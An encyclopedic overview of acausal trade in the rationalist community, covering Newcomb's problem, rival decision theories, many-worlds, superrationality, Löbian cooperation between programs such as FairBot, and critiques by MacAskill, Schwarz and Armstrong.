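# Acausal trade and many-worlds reasoning in the rationalist community, including Roko's basilisk and the lottery-ticket proposal

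## Background: choosing when others can predict you, and what many-worlds says

Acausal trade is a supposed exchange between two agents that have no contact with each other. Each acts for the other's benefit because it predicts that the other will do the same, though neither can check afterwards whether the other did. Acausal blackmail replaces the benefit with a threat. An agent is supposed to comply because it predicts that another agent, with which it has no contact, would punish refusal. Both ideas developed in the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who use probability theory and research on cognitive bias to try to reason better. Many of them expect that humans will one day build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, and much of the debate about acausal trade concerns what such a machine would do.

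The community's main forum is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in February 2009. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had previously written on Overcoming Bias, a blog he ran with the economist Robin Hanson. His long series of essays there, the Sequences, gave LessWrong much of its vocabulary. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute worked on how to give a superintelligence safe goals. That work led Yudkowsky to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because an AI has to choose by some rule and its builders should know what choices that rule produces.

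### Newcomb's problem

Most of the relevant decision theory grew out of one puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. The player knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the choice, and that it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

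| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box compares the average payoffs of the two choices. Suppose the predictor guesses right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes one box then expects *p* × $1,000,000. A player who takes both expects *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. If *p* is 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

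The argument for taking both boxes is that the player's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, because one act does better than the other whether or not the money is there.

When Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students, almost everyone found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was "just being silly" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Philosophers are still divided. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers a hundred questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered this one favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one,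 and nearly a third gave another reply. Two boxes were much more popular among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, of whom 73% would take both and 21% would take one. The wider public may prefer one box. When *Scientific American* invited readers to send in their choices in 1974, 483 of the 652 who wrote would have taken one box, though they were not a random sample. On LessWrong, one box is the usual answer.

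### Causal, evidential and logical decision theories

Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, traces the theory to a letter that Robert Stalnaker sent to David Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the idea out in print in 1978, and Lewis gave his own version in 1981. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes the calculation as imagining the universe as it stands at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forwards. In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the box. The act cannot alter *q*, so the predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

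Critics of causal decision theory point out that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the puzzle rewards irrationality, and that each of those people would have been $1,000 richer with both boxes. They can also concede, as Weirich notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to acquire a disposition beforehand to take one box. This is a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that may not be in one's interest when the time comes. It helps only a player who has the chance to prepare. If the predictor studied the player before the player had heard of the game, causal decision theory still leads the player to take both boxes and, most likely, get $1,000.

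Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, is the rule that one should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. An evidential agent takes one box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. The theory has trouble with other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for some harmless food and a fatal disease. Eating the food is then a sign of the disease, so an evidential agent seems to have a reason to avoid it, even though avoiding it does not prevent the disease. Defenders reply that a person who notices the craving already has the bad news, so eating the food adds none. Whether this reply covers every such case is still disputed.

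Logical decision theories are a newer family, in which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference entry, says one should decide as though choosing "the logical output of your decision algorithm". A good predictor must in some way have worked out what the player's procedure yields. The player's act and the predictor's guess therefore both depend on that output, and the player does best if it is "one box". Genes do not work out anyone's decisions, so the logical agent eats the food. The logical agent also takes both boxes, as the causal agent does, if the predictor filled the opaque box without regard to what the player would do. The right choice for a logical agent thus depends on whether the other party's behaviour is really tied to that choice. The same question arises in the one-shot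 Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people who cannot communicate must each decide whether to cooperate.

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, the earliest member of the family, on LessWrong in 2009 and described it at length in a 2010 manuscript. He took the diagrams of cause and effect that causal decision theorists use and added a point for the output of the agent's own computation, with arrows from it to the act and to every prediction of the act. No one has fully formalised the theory. Its user has to draw the arrows by hand, because no general method exists for telling which facts in the world depend on the output of a given computation. A fixed procedure also has only one possible output, so asking what would have happened if it had produced another is a little like asking what would follow if seven plus five made thirteen. Nobody has a settled account of how to reason from such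 a supposition.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular LessWrong contributor, proposed updateless decision theory, also in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything, rather than choosing the best act given what it has just learned. Vladimir Nesov illustrated the difference with an example he posted on LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. The updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, when the $100 can no longer bring it anything. A timeless agent takes account of the result it has seen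 and keeps its money.

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI introduced functional decision theory in a paper for academic philosophers. The theory treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function and has the agent ask which output of that function would lead to the best results. It is close to the earlier theories but presented more neatly, and it has the same puzzle about impossible outputs. Academic decision theorists still mostly debate the older question of causal versus evidential theories. A LessWrong entry, *Causal decision theory*, includes the complaint that they declined to hear the newer criticism at all. PhilPapers did not ask about the logical theories, so there is no figure for their support among philosophers, though it is safe to call them a minority view.

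### The many-worlds interpretation

The second body of ideas comes from physics. Physicists describe an unobserved quantum system by a wavefunction, a mathematical object that can combine several possible states at once and changes smoothly over time according to Schrödinger's equation. A measurement, however, always shows one definite result. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks follow, the measurement reduces the combination to a single outcome. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the combination persists and every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality with a copy of the observer who sees only that outcome. Physicists later named this view the many-worlds interpretation.

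An electron's spin can be measured as "up" or "down". Before the measurement, its state is *a*·(up) + *b*·(down), where *a* and *b* are numbers given by quantum theory. Afterwards, if Everett was right, the state is *a*·(up, and the observer sees up) + *b*·(down, and the observer sees down). Under the Born rule, which the physicist Max Born stated in 1926, the probability of seeing "up" is the square of the size of *a*, and the probability of seeing "down" is the square of the size of *b*. In the many-worlds picture, these squares are the branch weights, so each branch's weight equals the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives to its outcome.

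The weight of branches is different from their number. If the squares are 0.9 and 0.1, the measurement still has two outcomes, and an observer sees each of them; the branches differ only in weight. Weights multiply over successive splits, so someone who bets on ten fair quantum coin tosses wins them all in some branch, but that branch has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights of all the branches after a split add up to the weight before it, so a gamble cannot increase the total.

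In many-worlds, every outcome is certain to happen, so it is not obvious why a branch's weight should behave like a probability. In the *Nature* feature *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, Gibney (2025) lists this among the interpretation's drawbacks, saying it is unclear whether many-worlds can account for physicists' ability to predict that some outcomes are more likely than others. Defenders of many-worlds have offered several derivations of the Born rule, but it is also disputed whether branch weights should guide choice at all.

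Once branches have separated, no signal can pass between them. Schrödinger's equation is linear, so each part of the wavefunction develops as it would if the other parts were absent. In principle, two parts can still interfere with each other, as they do in laboratory experiments on single particles. For anything as large as a person, decoherence soon makes such interference impossible in practice, because the system keeps leaving traces of its state in the surrounding air and light. According to Scientific American's *The Many Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, followers of Everett use decoherence to explain how parallel branches form and become independent. Physicists can study decoherence in experiments, but people who believe in a single world accept it too, so those experiments do not show that other branches exist. Acausal trade between branches therefore cannot involve people in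 one branch paying or warning people in another. At most, they can work out what the others are likely to do, and the branches' common past makes this easier.

Many-worlds is a minority view among physicists. *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and Gibney reports that of the 1,101 who answered, 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% chose approaches in which a quantum state describes only information, and 15% chose many-worlds. The last figure may be slightly too high, since the questionnaire wrongly grouped many-worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was actually correct. Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, found that 11% of the 1,675 people who answered an open online poll in *Physics Magazine* favoured many-worlds,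 while 35.7% favoured Copenhagen. Support is somewhat higher among philosophers. In the PhilPapers results, 19% of the 556 who answered the question favoured many-worlds, about as many as favoured its main rivals. None of these surveys used a random sample, but they put support at roughly a tenth to a fifth. Yudkowsky argued at length in the Sequences that many-worlds is plainly correct, and writers on LessWrong often take it for granted.

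### Branches, distant regions and merely possible worlds

People arguing about acausal trade often move from other branches to other places in a very large universe, then to worlds that merely could have existed. Someone in any of these might be living a life much like one's own, beyond any contact. But the three cases are otherwise quite different, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

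| | Other branches | Distant regions | Merely possible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real if | many-worlds is correct | space extends far beyond what telescopes can reach | nobody needs them to be real; a few philosophers think they are |
| In common with the chooser | all history up to the split | the laws of physics, as far as anyone knows | possibly nothing |
| Relative importance | branch weight | number of inhabitants, which has no clear meaning if space is infinite | only the chooser's own probabilities |

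A distant region is an ordinary part of space whose light has not had time to reach us and, because space is expanding, may never do so. If the universe is large enough, some such regions contain civilisations, and in an infinite universe with enough variety some would contain near-duplicates of Earth. None of this depends on quantum mechanics, so someone who rejects many-worlds can accept it. Many-worlds does not imply that every imaginable world exists, because a branch exists only if Schrödinger's equation gives it some weight. Possible worlds have no such restriction, but only 5% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey thought that they exist as concrete places, while 55% regarded them as abstract, like numbers, and 30% denied that there are any.

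The difference can change what a player does in Nesov's coin game. The coin has come up tails, and the player is deciding whether to hand over the $100. If the coin was a quantum device and many-worlds is correct, heads also came up in another branch of equal weight, where a copy of the player received $10,000 because the predictor foresaw that the player here would pay. The payment then looks like a transfer between two real people. If there is only one branch but the universe is vast, a duplicate of the player very far away may have seen heads in an identical game. If neither is true, nobody received the $10,000, and the player is paying $100 for the sake of something that might have happened. An updateless agent pays in every version, but someone who cares about real people and is not persuaded by updateless reasoning may pay in some versions and refuse in others.

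### Coherent extrapolated volition and exact simulations

Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also come up in the debate. In its early years LessWrong used "friendly AI" for a superintelligence that preserves what humans value, and "unfriendly AI" for one that does not. CEV, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, was his main suggestion for how to specify a friendly AI. Nobody can write down a complete list of what people value, and a list from any one century would probably look barbaric in the next. He therefore suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act where those improved wishes agree. CEV described a goal but included no method for computing the answer and no guarantee that people's improved wishes would agree on much.

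The other idea is that an exact simulation of a person is that person. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky argued from physics that particles of the same kind have no individual identity, so remaining the same person depends on keeping the same pattern rather than the same atoms. If he is right, a computer running a perfect copy of someone's mind would contain that person, and anything the copy suffered would happen to them.

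The view affects Newcomb's problem if the predictor makes its guess by running an exact simulation of the player. While deciding, the player cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the chance of being the simulation is one half, and the player wants the original to end up rich. Taking one box then has an expected gain of $500,000 from the case where the player is the simulation, and an expected cost of $500 from the case where they are the original. Even a causal decision theorist should therefore take one box, as long as the chance of being the simulation is above roughly one in a thousand. The argument works only if the simulation is conscious, or at least reasons exactly as the original does. The simulation does not strictly have to *be* the original, provided the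 player cares about the original's winnings.

A threat against one's simulated self also requires that the simulation be conscious and that one have a reason to fear its suffering as one's own, even if it runs long after one's death. Philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires. In the PhilPapers survey, the most popular account was functionalism, roughly the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, but only 33% favoured it. On personal identity, 44% held that psychological facts make someone the same person over time, while 19% favoured biological facts. If a digital emulation replaced a person's brain, 27% said the person would survive and 54% said the person would die. For a teletransporter that rebuilds the body out of new matter, 35% said the person would survive and 40% said the person would die. The survey had no question about an exact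 simulation that exists in addition to the original. Many philosophers who think a person could survive replacement would not say the same of an extra copy, because two separate beings can hardly both be the same person. Support for the simulation view is therefore probably below 27%.

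## Two agents who never meet: how acausal trade is supposed to work

The argument for acausal trade begins with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate and will never play again, and each cares only about their own winnings. Each cell of the table gives your winnings first and the other player's second.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
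|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10, $10 | $0, $15 |
| You defect | $15, $0 | $1, $1 |

A causal decision theorist defects. If *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $10 × *q*, while defecting is worth $15 × *q* + $1 × (1 − *q*). Defecting is worth $1 + $4 × *q* more, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get $1 each, although they could have got $10 each by cooperating.

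An evidential decision theorist also considers what their own choice indicates about the other player's. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever it is. Cooperating is worth $10 × *p* on average. Defecting is worth $15 − $14 × *p* on average, because it yields $1 if the other player also defects and $15 otherwise. Cooperating is better if *p* is above 0.625. At *p* = 0.9, cooperating is worth $9 and defecting $2.40. At *p* = 0.5, where one choice carries no information about the other, cooperating is worth $5 and defecting $8.

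How alike the agents must be for the argument to work depends on the payoffs. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for the other to receive $1,000,000. Each can then cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. A probability *p* of just over 0.5005 that they choose alike is enough for cooperation, the same figure as in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, with each prisoner serving as a rough simulation of the other.

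It is less clear why *p* should be high between strangers. A shared influence, such as schooling, might push both towards the same choice. But if it works through Alice's inclinations, she can notice the inclination before she acts, and her act then gives her no further evidence about Sue. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, answered in 2014 that the two may share a way of deliberating, and that Alice cannot know what she will decide until she has finished deliberating. Neal accepts that her choice can be evidence about Sue's, but only while she is unsure how common cooperation is among people like them.

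That restriction matters in the $10 game. Suppose Alice thinks every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% is equally likely and treats her own choice as a sample of one. Then *p* is two-thirds, just high enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. If she had already seen one person from the same population cooperate and another defect, *p* would fall to 0.6, and an evidential reasoner should defect. Merely belonging to the same population gives a fairly weak correlation, and a little ordinary knowledge about that population weakens it further.

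### Superrationality

A bolder argument sets *p* at 1. If the Prisoner's Dilemma has a correct solution, two perfectly rational players will both find it, just as two good students doing the same sum will get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then $10 each if they cooperate and $1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made a similar argument in the 1960s. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, named this reasoning superrationality and popularised it in his *Scientific American* column in 1983.

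*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) defines superrationality formally. An action is superrational if, when all players act alike, no other action would give any of them a higher payoff. The players may also share a procedure for choosing at random, and one of Hofstadter's puzzles shows why they might need to. Twenty people who don't know who the others are receive an offer of a billion dollars. If exactly one of them asks for the money, that person gets it. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

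Nobody wins if everyone asks or if no one does. If each person asks with probability *d*, the chance that exactly one does is 20 × *d* × (1 − *d*)^19, which is highest at *d* = 1/20. A superrational player therefore rolls a twenty-sided die and asks only if it lands on one particular face. There is then about a 38% chance that exactly one person asks and about a 36% chance that nobody does, and each player's expected winnings are roughly $19 million.

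The puzzle also shows how much superrationality requires of the players. If a player is sure that the other nineteen will roll their dice as agreed, asking for the billion without rolling gives that player a 38% chance of getting it, while staying silent gives no chance. Every player therefore has a very large incentive to skip the roll. The plan works only if each player believes that if they skipped it, the others would have skipped it too.

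Even people selected for it do not reliably reason like this. In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends, many of them scientists, and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If the choices differed, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

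Similar reasoning does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language models played a game of this type after learning how similar their partner was. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with a partner described as 80% similar because it calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. In another run at 80%, it defected. It also defected in a run at 100%, reasoning that both players would see that defecting is better whatever the other does. Two identical players who use this causal reasoning will both defect.

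Tohmé and Viglizzo show that superrationality has a further limit, which matters more for trade, because it needs a game that looks the same from every player's side. For example, a couple may want to spend the evening together, but one would rather watch boxing and the other ballet. No shared choice is best for both, so superrationality gives no answer. Trade is most useful between parties who want different things, and such parties normally face this problem.

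The computer scientist Gary Drescher applied the idea to ethics in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He argued that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it does not cause, if the two are linked so that one would not happen without the other. If I help a stranger at a loss to myself, I do not cause anyone to help me. But other agents who reason as I do will help in similar circumstances, and I may be the one who needs help. Drescher saw this as a basis for something like the Golden Rule. His agents still had to be alike, so that each could work out what the others would do from facts about itself.

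### Trade between agents that want different things

The LessWrong wiki's article on acausal trade, most of which Joshua Fox wrote in 2012, does not require the agents to be alike. They can have different goals, and their only evidence of each other may be a guess that such agents probably exist. One might even live in the other's future. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Acausal trade*, calls this a "speculative" form of cooperation.

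Fox illustrates acausal trade with two agents, one that values time most and one that values space most. Neither can choose where it will run. If the agent that values time finds itself somewhere with plenty of space but little time, it can do little for its own goal but a great deal for the other agent's. The agent that values space may be in the opposite position somewhere else. Both would do better if each worked toward the other's goal, although neither will ever see the result.

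Suppose two agents can each give up 1 unit of whatever they value to bring the other 10. If both help, each is 9 units better off than if neither does. An agent deciding alone has to consider the chance that a partner exists who will help because the first one does. If that chance is *c*, helping has an expected value of 10 × *c* − 1, so it is worthwhile when *c* is above 10%. Agents that help everyone or nobody do not count towards *c*, since they would act the same way whatever the first agent did.

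For a partner to count, several things have to be true of it:

- It exists, or existed, or will exist.
- It can predict what the first agent does, and the first agent can predict what it does.
- Its act depends on that prediction, so that it would not help an agent that it expected to refuse.
- It is able to provide something that the first agent wants, and it wants something in return. Each must also value what happens in places that it will never observe.
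- Both arrive at the same terms, without having negotiated.

These requirements all lower *c*. If each has a 60% chance of being met, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five hold is about 8%, and helping is a bad bet. At 70% each, the chance is about 17%, and helping is a good bet. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities, but moderate doubt about each requirement can be enough to make a trade not worthwhile, even if it returns ten times what the agent gives up.

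A commenter on the wiki article asked whether acausal trade was anything more than maximising expected value, applied to parts of the universe that nobody can observe. Much of it is that, but the agent also uses its own decision when estimating what the unseen agents will do.

Fox also suggests treating the problem as a search, with unlimited computing power, through all possible programs for the one that would best serve an agent's goal. Since both agents do best if both have the "trading" feature, he concludes that they will trade. This skips a step, because the best program for one agent depends on the other's program. If the agent that values space ignores everyone else, the agent that values time should do the same. Never trading is therefore as stable as trading, and Fox still has to explain how the agents would reach the better outcome.

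### Programs that read each other's code

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that certain programs can achieve mutual cooperation. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, now usually called CliqueBot, that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit either one. But adding a single comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

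*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that judge an opponent by what it will do rather than by how its code is written. The paper came out of a MIRI workshop, and Yudkowsky was one of its six authors. Its simplest example, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system of arithmetic it uses proves only true statements.

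Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, even though each needs a proof about the other first. If they relied on simulation instead, each program would have to run the other, which would be running the first, and so on without end. Slepnev's proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", the system can also prove S.

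1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
2. Each FairBot would eventually find that proof, learn from it that its opponent cooperates, and so cooperate. If the statement has a proof, it is therefore true.
3. The formal system can establish this by examining the two programs, without knowing whether any such proof exists.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

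The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and use different systems of arithmetic. FairBot's weakness as a trader is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would get that program's help anyway. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

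FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it looks for, so no physical computer could run it. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. The theorem implies that two FairBots with a limited search cooperate if the limit is high enough. The same is true of two different programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two FairBots would cooperate, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument at first.

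No one yet knows how high the limit has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest limit at which two very simple programs cooperate. The logic itself is well supported, because Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have checked the cooperation of such length-limited programs by computer. Other researchers have returned to simulation. They avoid the endless loop by having each program, on a small, random fraction of occasions, act without simulating its opponent. Levine reports that supporters of this approach consider it more robust than proof search.

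None of this makes cooperation inevitable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if an outcome of the ordinary game is stable and the players do not randomise, it remains stable when programs can read each other. This includes mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There is also no best program to submit because, as Barasz and colleagues point out, someone can always write an opponent that punishes one particular program and rewards all the others. They also found that in games with several good outcomes, such as the couple's choice between boxing and ballet, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of bargaining without solving it.

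Practical results have been less encouraging than the theory. In a 2013 tournament, the competing programs received each other's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

### From programs to strangers

The theorems assume that each player is a program that receives the other's exact code, that this code is what will run, and that each player has time for a possibly enormous search. Humans meet none of these conditions. They cannot inspect each other's minds, they can act friendly and then do something else, and they change their minds for reasons they could not have stated in advance. Levine notes that people make up for this with contracts, treaties and audits, all of which require contact. Barasz and colleagues write that human skill at reading other people bears "only the slightest analogy"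 to their setup. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

Very advanced AIs might come closer, since they are programs. But the theorems assume that FairBot already has its opponent's code, and handing over code is a form of contact. Even advanced AIs, if they never met, would have to deduce each other's code, or at least its relevant features, from general knowledge of what kinds of agents tend to arise.

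Duclaux and colleagues show what happens when each program receives only partial information about its opponent. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If both players can do this, the stable outcomes (again without randomising) are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect, because an opponent can reward cooperation only if it can tell cooperation from defection.

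An agent that knows another only as a likely member of some broad class seems unable to tell whether that particular member keeps its side of the trade. Supporters of acausal trade have to answer that a sufficiently intelligent agent could deduce the other's decision, even a decision to cheat. That may be possible for simple agents whose design follows from their goals. It is much harder to believe of humans, whose decisions depend on accidents of biology and history that an agent with no access to their past could not know.

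### Is the other agent's act already settled?

Causal decision theorists object to acausal trade because a distant agent's actions don't depend on what happens here. An agent that gives something up for the distant agent's benefit therefore gets nothing in return. Neal applies this to Alice and Sue and concludes that both should defect. Neal adds that Sue's choice is as much evidence about Mary, or any other embezzler of the same type, as it is about Alice. On this view, the correlation between Alice and Sue is a fact about a population, and acting on it would be like avoiding a harmless food because people with a fatal gene like it.

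Critch replies with an example in which two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other. But no program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate, so the gain that a causal reasoner might expect from printing "defect" is not available. Critch concludes that a program whose code is open to others should not treat its decision as independent of theirs.

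A causal decision theorist can accept these theorems and explain the results as ordinary precommitment. The opponent reads the program after it is written, so submitting FairBot causally affects what the opponent does. The theorems show that such a commitment can benefit the agent who makes it, which is consistent with causal decision theory. Agents that exchange no code cannot influence each other in this way, so the theorems give a causal decision theorist no reason to take part in acausal trade.

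Neal does accept that causal decision theory favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs an exact simulation of the player, since the player may be that simulation. The same reasoning would favour helping a distant agent that predicts in this way. This one exception allows a rather narrow kind of trade, between agents that have both the ability and the information to simulate each other in full detail.

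A related objection is that an agent could accept its partner's help and back out of its own side at the last moment. Fox replies that a good enough predictor would foresee this and not help. Suppose the partner certainly exists, helps only if it predicts help, and predicts correctly with probability *r*. Helping is then worth 10 × *r* − 1, and cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *r*), so helping is better if *r* is above 0.55. The predictor therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the calculation is evidential or logical, and a causal decision theorist would reject it for the same reason as before.

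### Objections to functional decision theory

Many supporters of acausal trade rely on functional decision theory or one of its relatives. Two philosophers have criticised that theory in detail.

In a 2019 LessWrong post, William MacAskill described a choice between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note with the prediction that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect anyone's opinion of you. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though doing so will kill you.

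The theory's defenders accept this. Someone with a policy of taking the left box will almost never find a bomb there and saves $100 in nearly every case, so the policy is excellent overall. MacAskill replies that a person who can see the bomb knows this is not one of those cases, so the policy's success in them doesn't help that person. The same dispute arises in acausal trade, where an agent might learn that its partner does not exist, or exists and has not kept its side of the trade. An updateless agent may still have to keep its own side if that policy looked good beforehand, as paying does in Nesov's coin game.

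MacAskill had a second complaint. He imagined two calculators that are identical except that one, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means to their users, and physics doesn't determine that. If so, there may be no fact about whether a distant mind runs "the same" decision procedure as mine, and functional decision theory can't recommend anything without such a fact. Its defenders can point out that causation has unclear cases too, but people generally agree about what causes what in everyday life, and nobody has a method for deciding which distant computations count as one's own.

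The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms in 2018. In one of his examples, a man wonders whether to have children. He is certain that they would make his life miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory advised against children, the man would probably never have been born, so it advises him to have them. Schwarz found this absurd because the man already exists, whatever he chooses now. A defender can reply that, in this example, people who reason otherwise mostly do not exist.

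Schwarz also questioned the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better in life. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal reasoner who cares about the other player will cooperate, without any new theory of choice. He wrote that if he had to design an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. This is a good answer for humans, who care about each other, but a weaker one for the agents acausal trade is meant for, which have unrelated goals, like the two that value time and space.

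Someone who rejects functional decision theory can still accept acausal trade on evidential grounds. The evidential argument requires only that the two agents' choices be correlated, not that the agents run the same procedure. Its weak point is that the correlation may be too small.

### Armstrong's barriers to trade

Other doubts remain even for someone who accepts the decision theory. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined them in a series of LessWrong posts, *Acausal trade* (2017). He imagined a large number of sealed rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent. Each agent can act only in its own room and will never learn who else exists.

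In his simplest case, two agents can each produce things that the other values. What an agent gives up to produce each additional small amount rises steadily, from almost nothing at first to as much as that amount brings in return once it has produced 1 unit. If both agents certainly exist, each should produce 1 unit for the other. Each gives up ½ and receives 1, so each gains ½ overall. If each exists only with probability *q*, each should produce only *q* units, giving up *q*²/2. The expected return is *q* × *q*, because the partner also produces only *q* units and exists only with probability *q*. The expected gain is therefore *q*²/2.

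Armstrong called this the "double decrease". If the chance that a partner exists falls by half, the gain falls to a quarter, because the agents that do exist also have less reason to contribute. At *q* = 0.1, the gain is 1% of what it would be if the partner were certain to exist. Anything else that makes a partner less likely, such as incompatible values or a refusal to trade, has the same effect.

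Unusual agents are a particular problem for acausal trade. Distant agents can form a statistical picture of who is likely to exist, but they cannot learn that any one agent does. An agent with rare values will therefore find few others producing what it wants, and it has little reason to produce what others want in return. Armstrong imagined that the power to decide what humanity does goes to one human whose way of deciding is unconnected with everyone else's. Distant agents cannot know this and will treat humanity as they would have anyway, so this person can give them nothing without being treated any worse. Humanity as a whole cannot plan to exploit this, because a plan would make the event predictable.

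Some values are easier to trade than others. An agent that wants staples and one that wants green things can both make green staples with almost no extra resources. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible is easy to trade with, because extra ones are valuable wherever they are, but someone who wants to raise the average quality of something is harder to trade with, because additional copies elsewhere may lower the average. Some goals cannot be served from a distance. If an agent wants a network in which every member knows every other member's name, a second network in a sealed room does not help.

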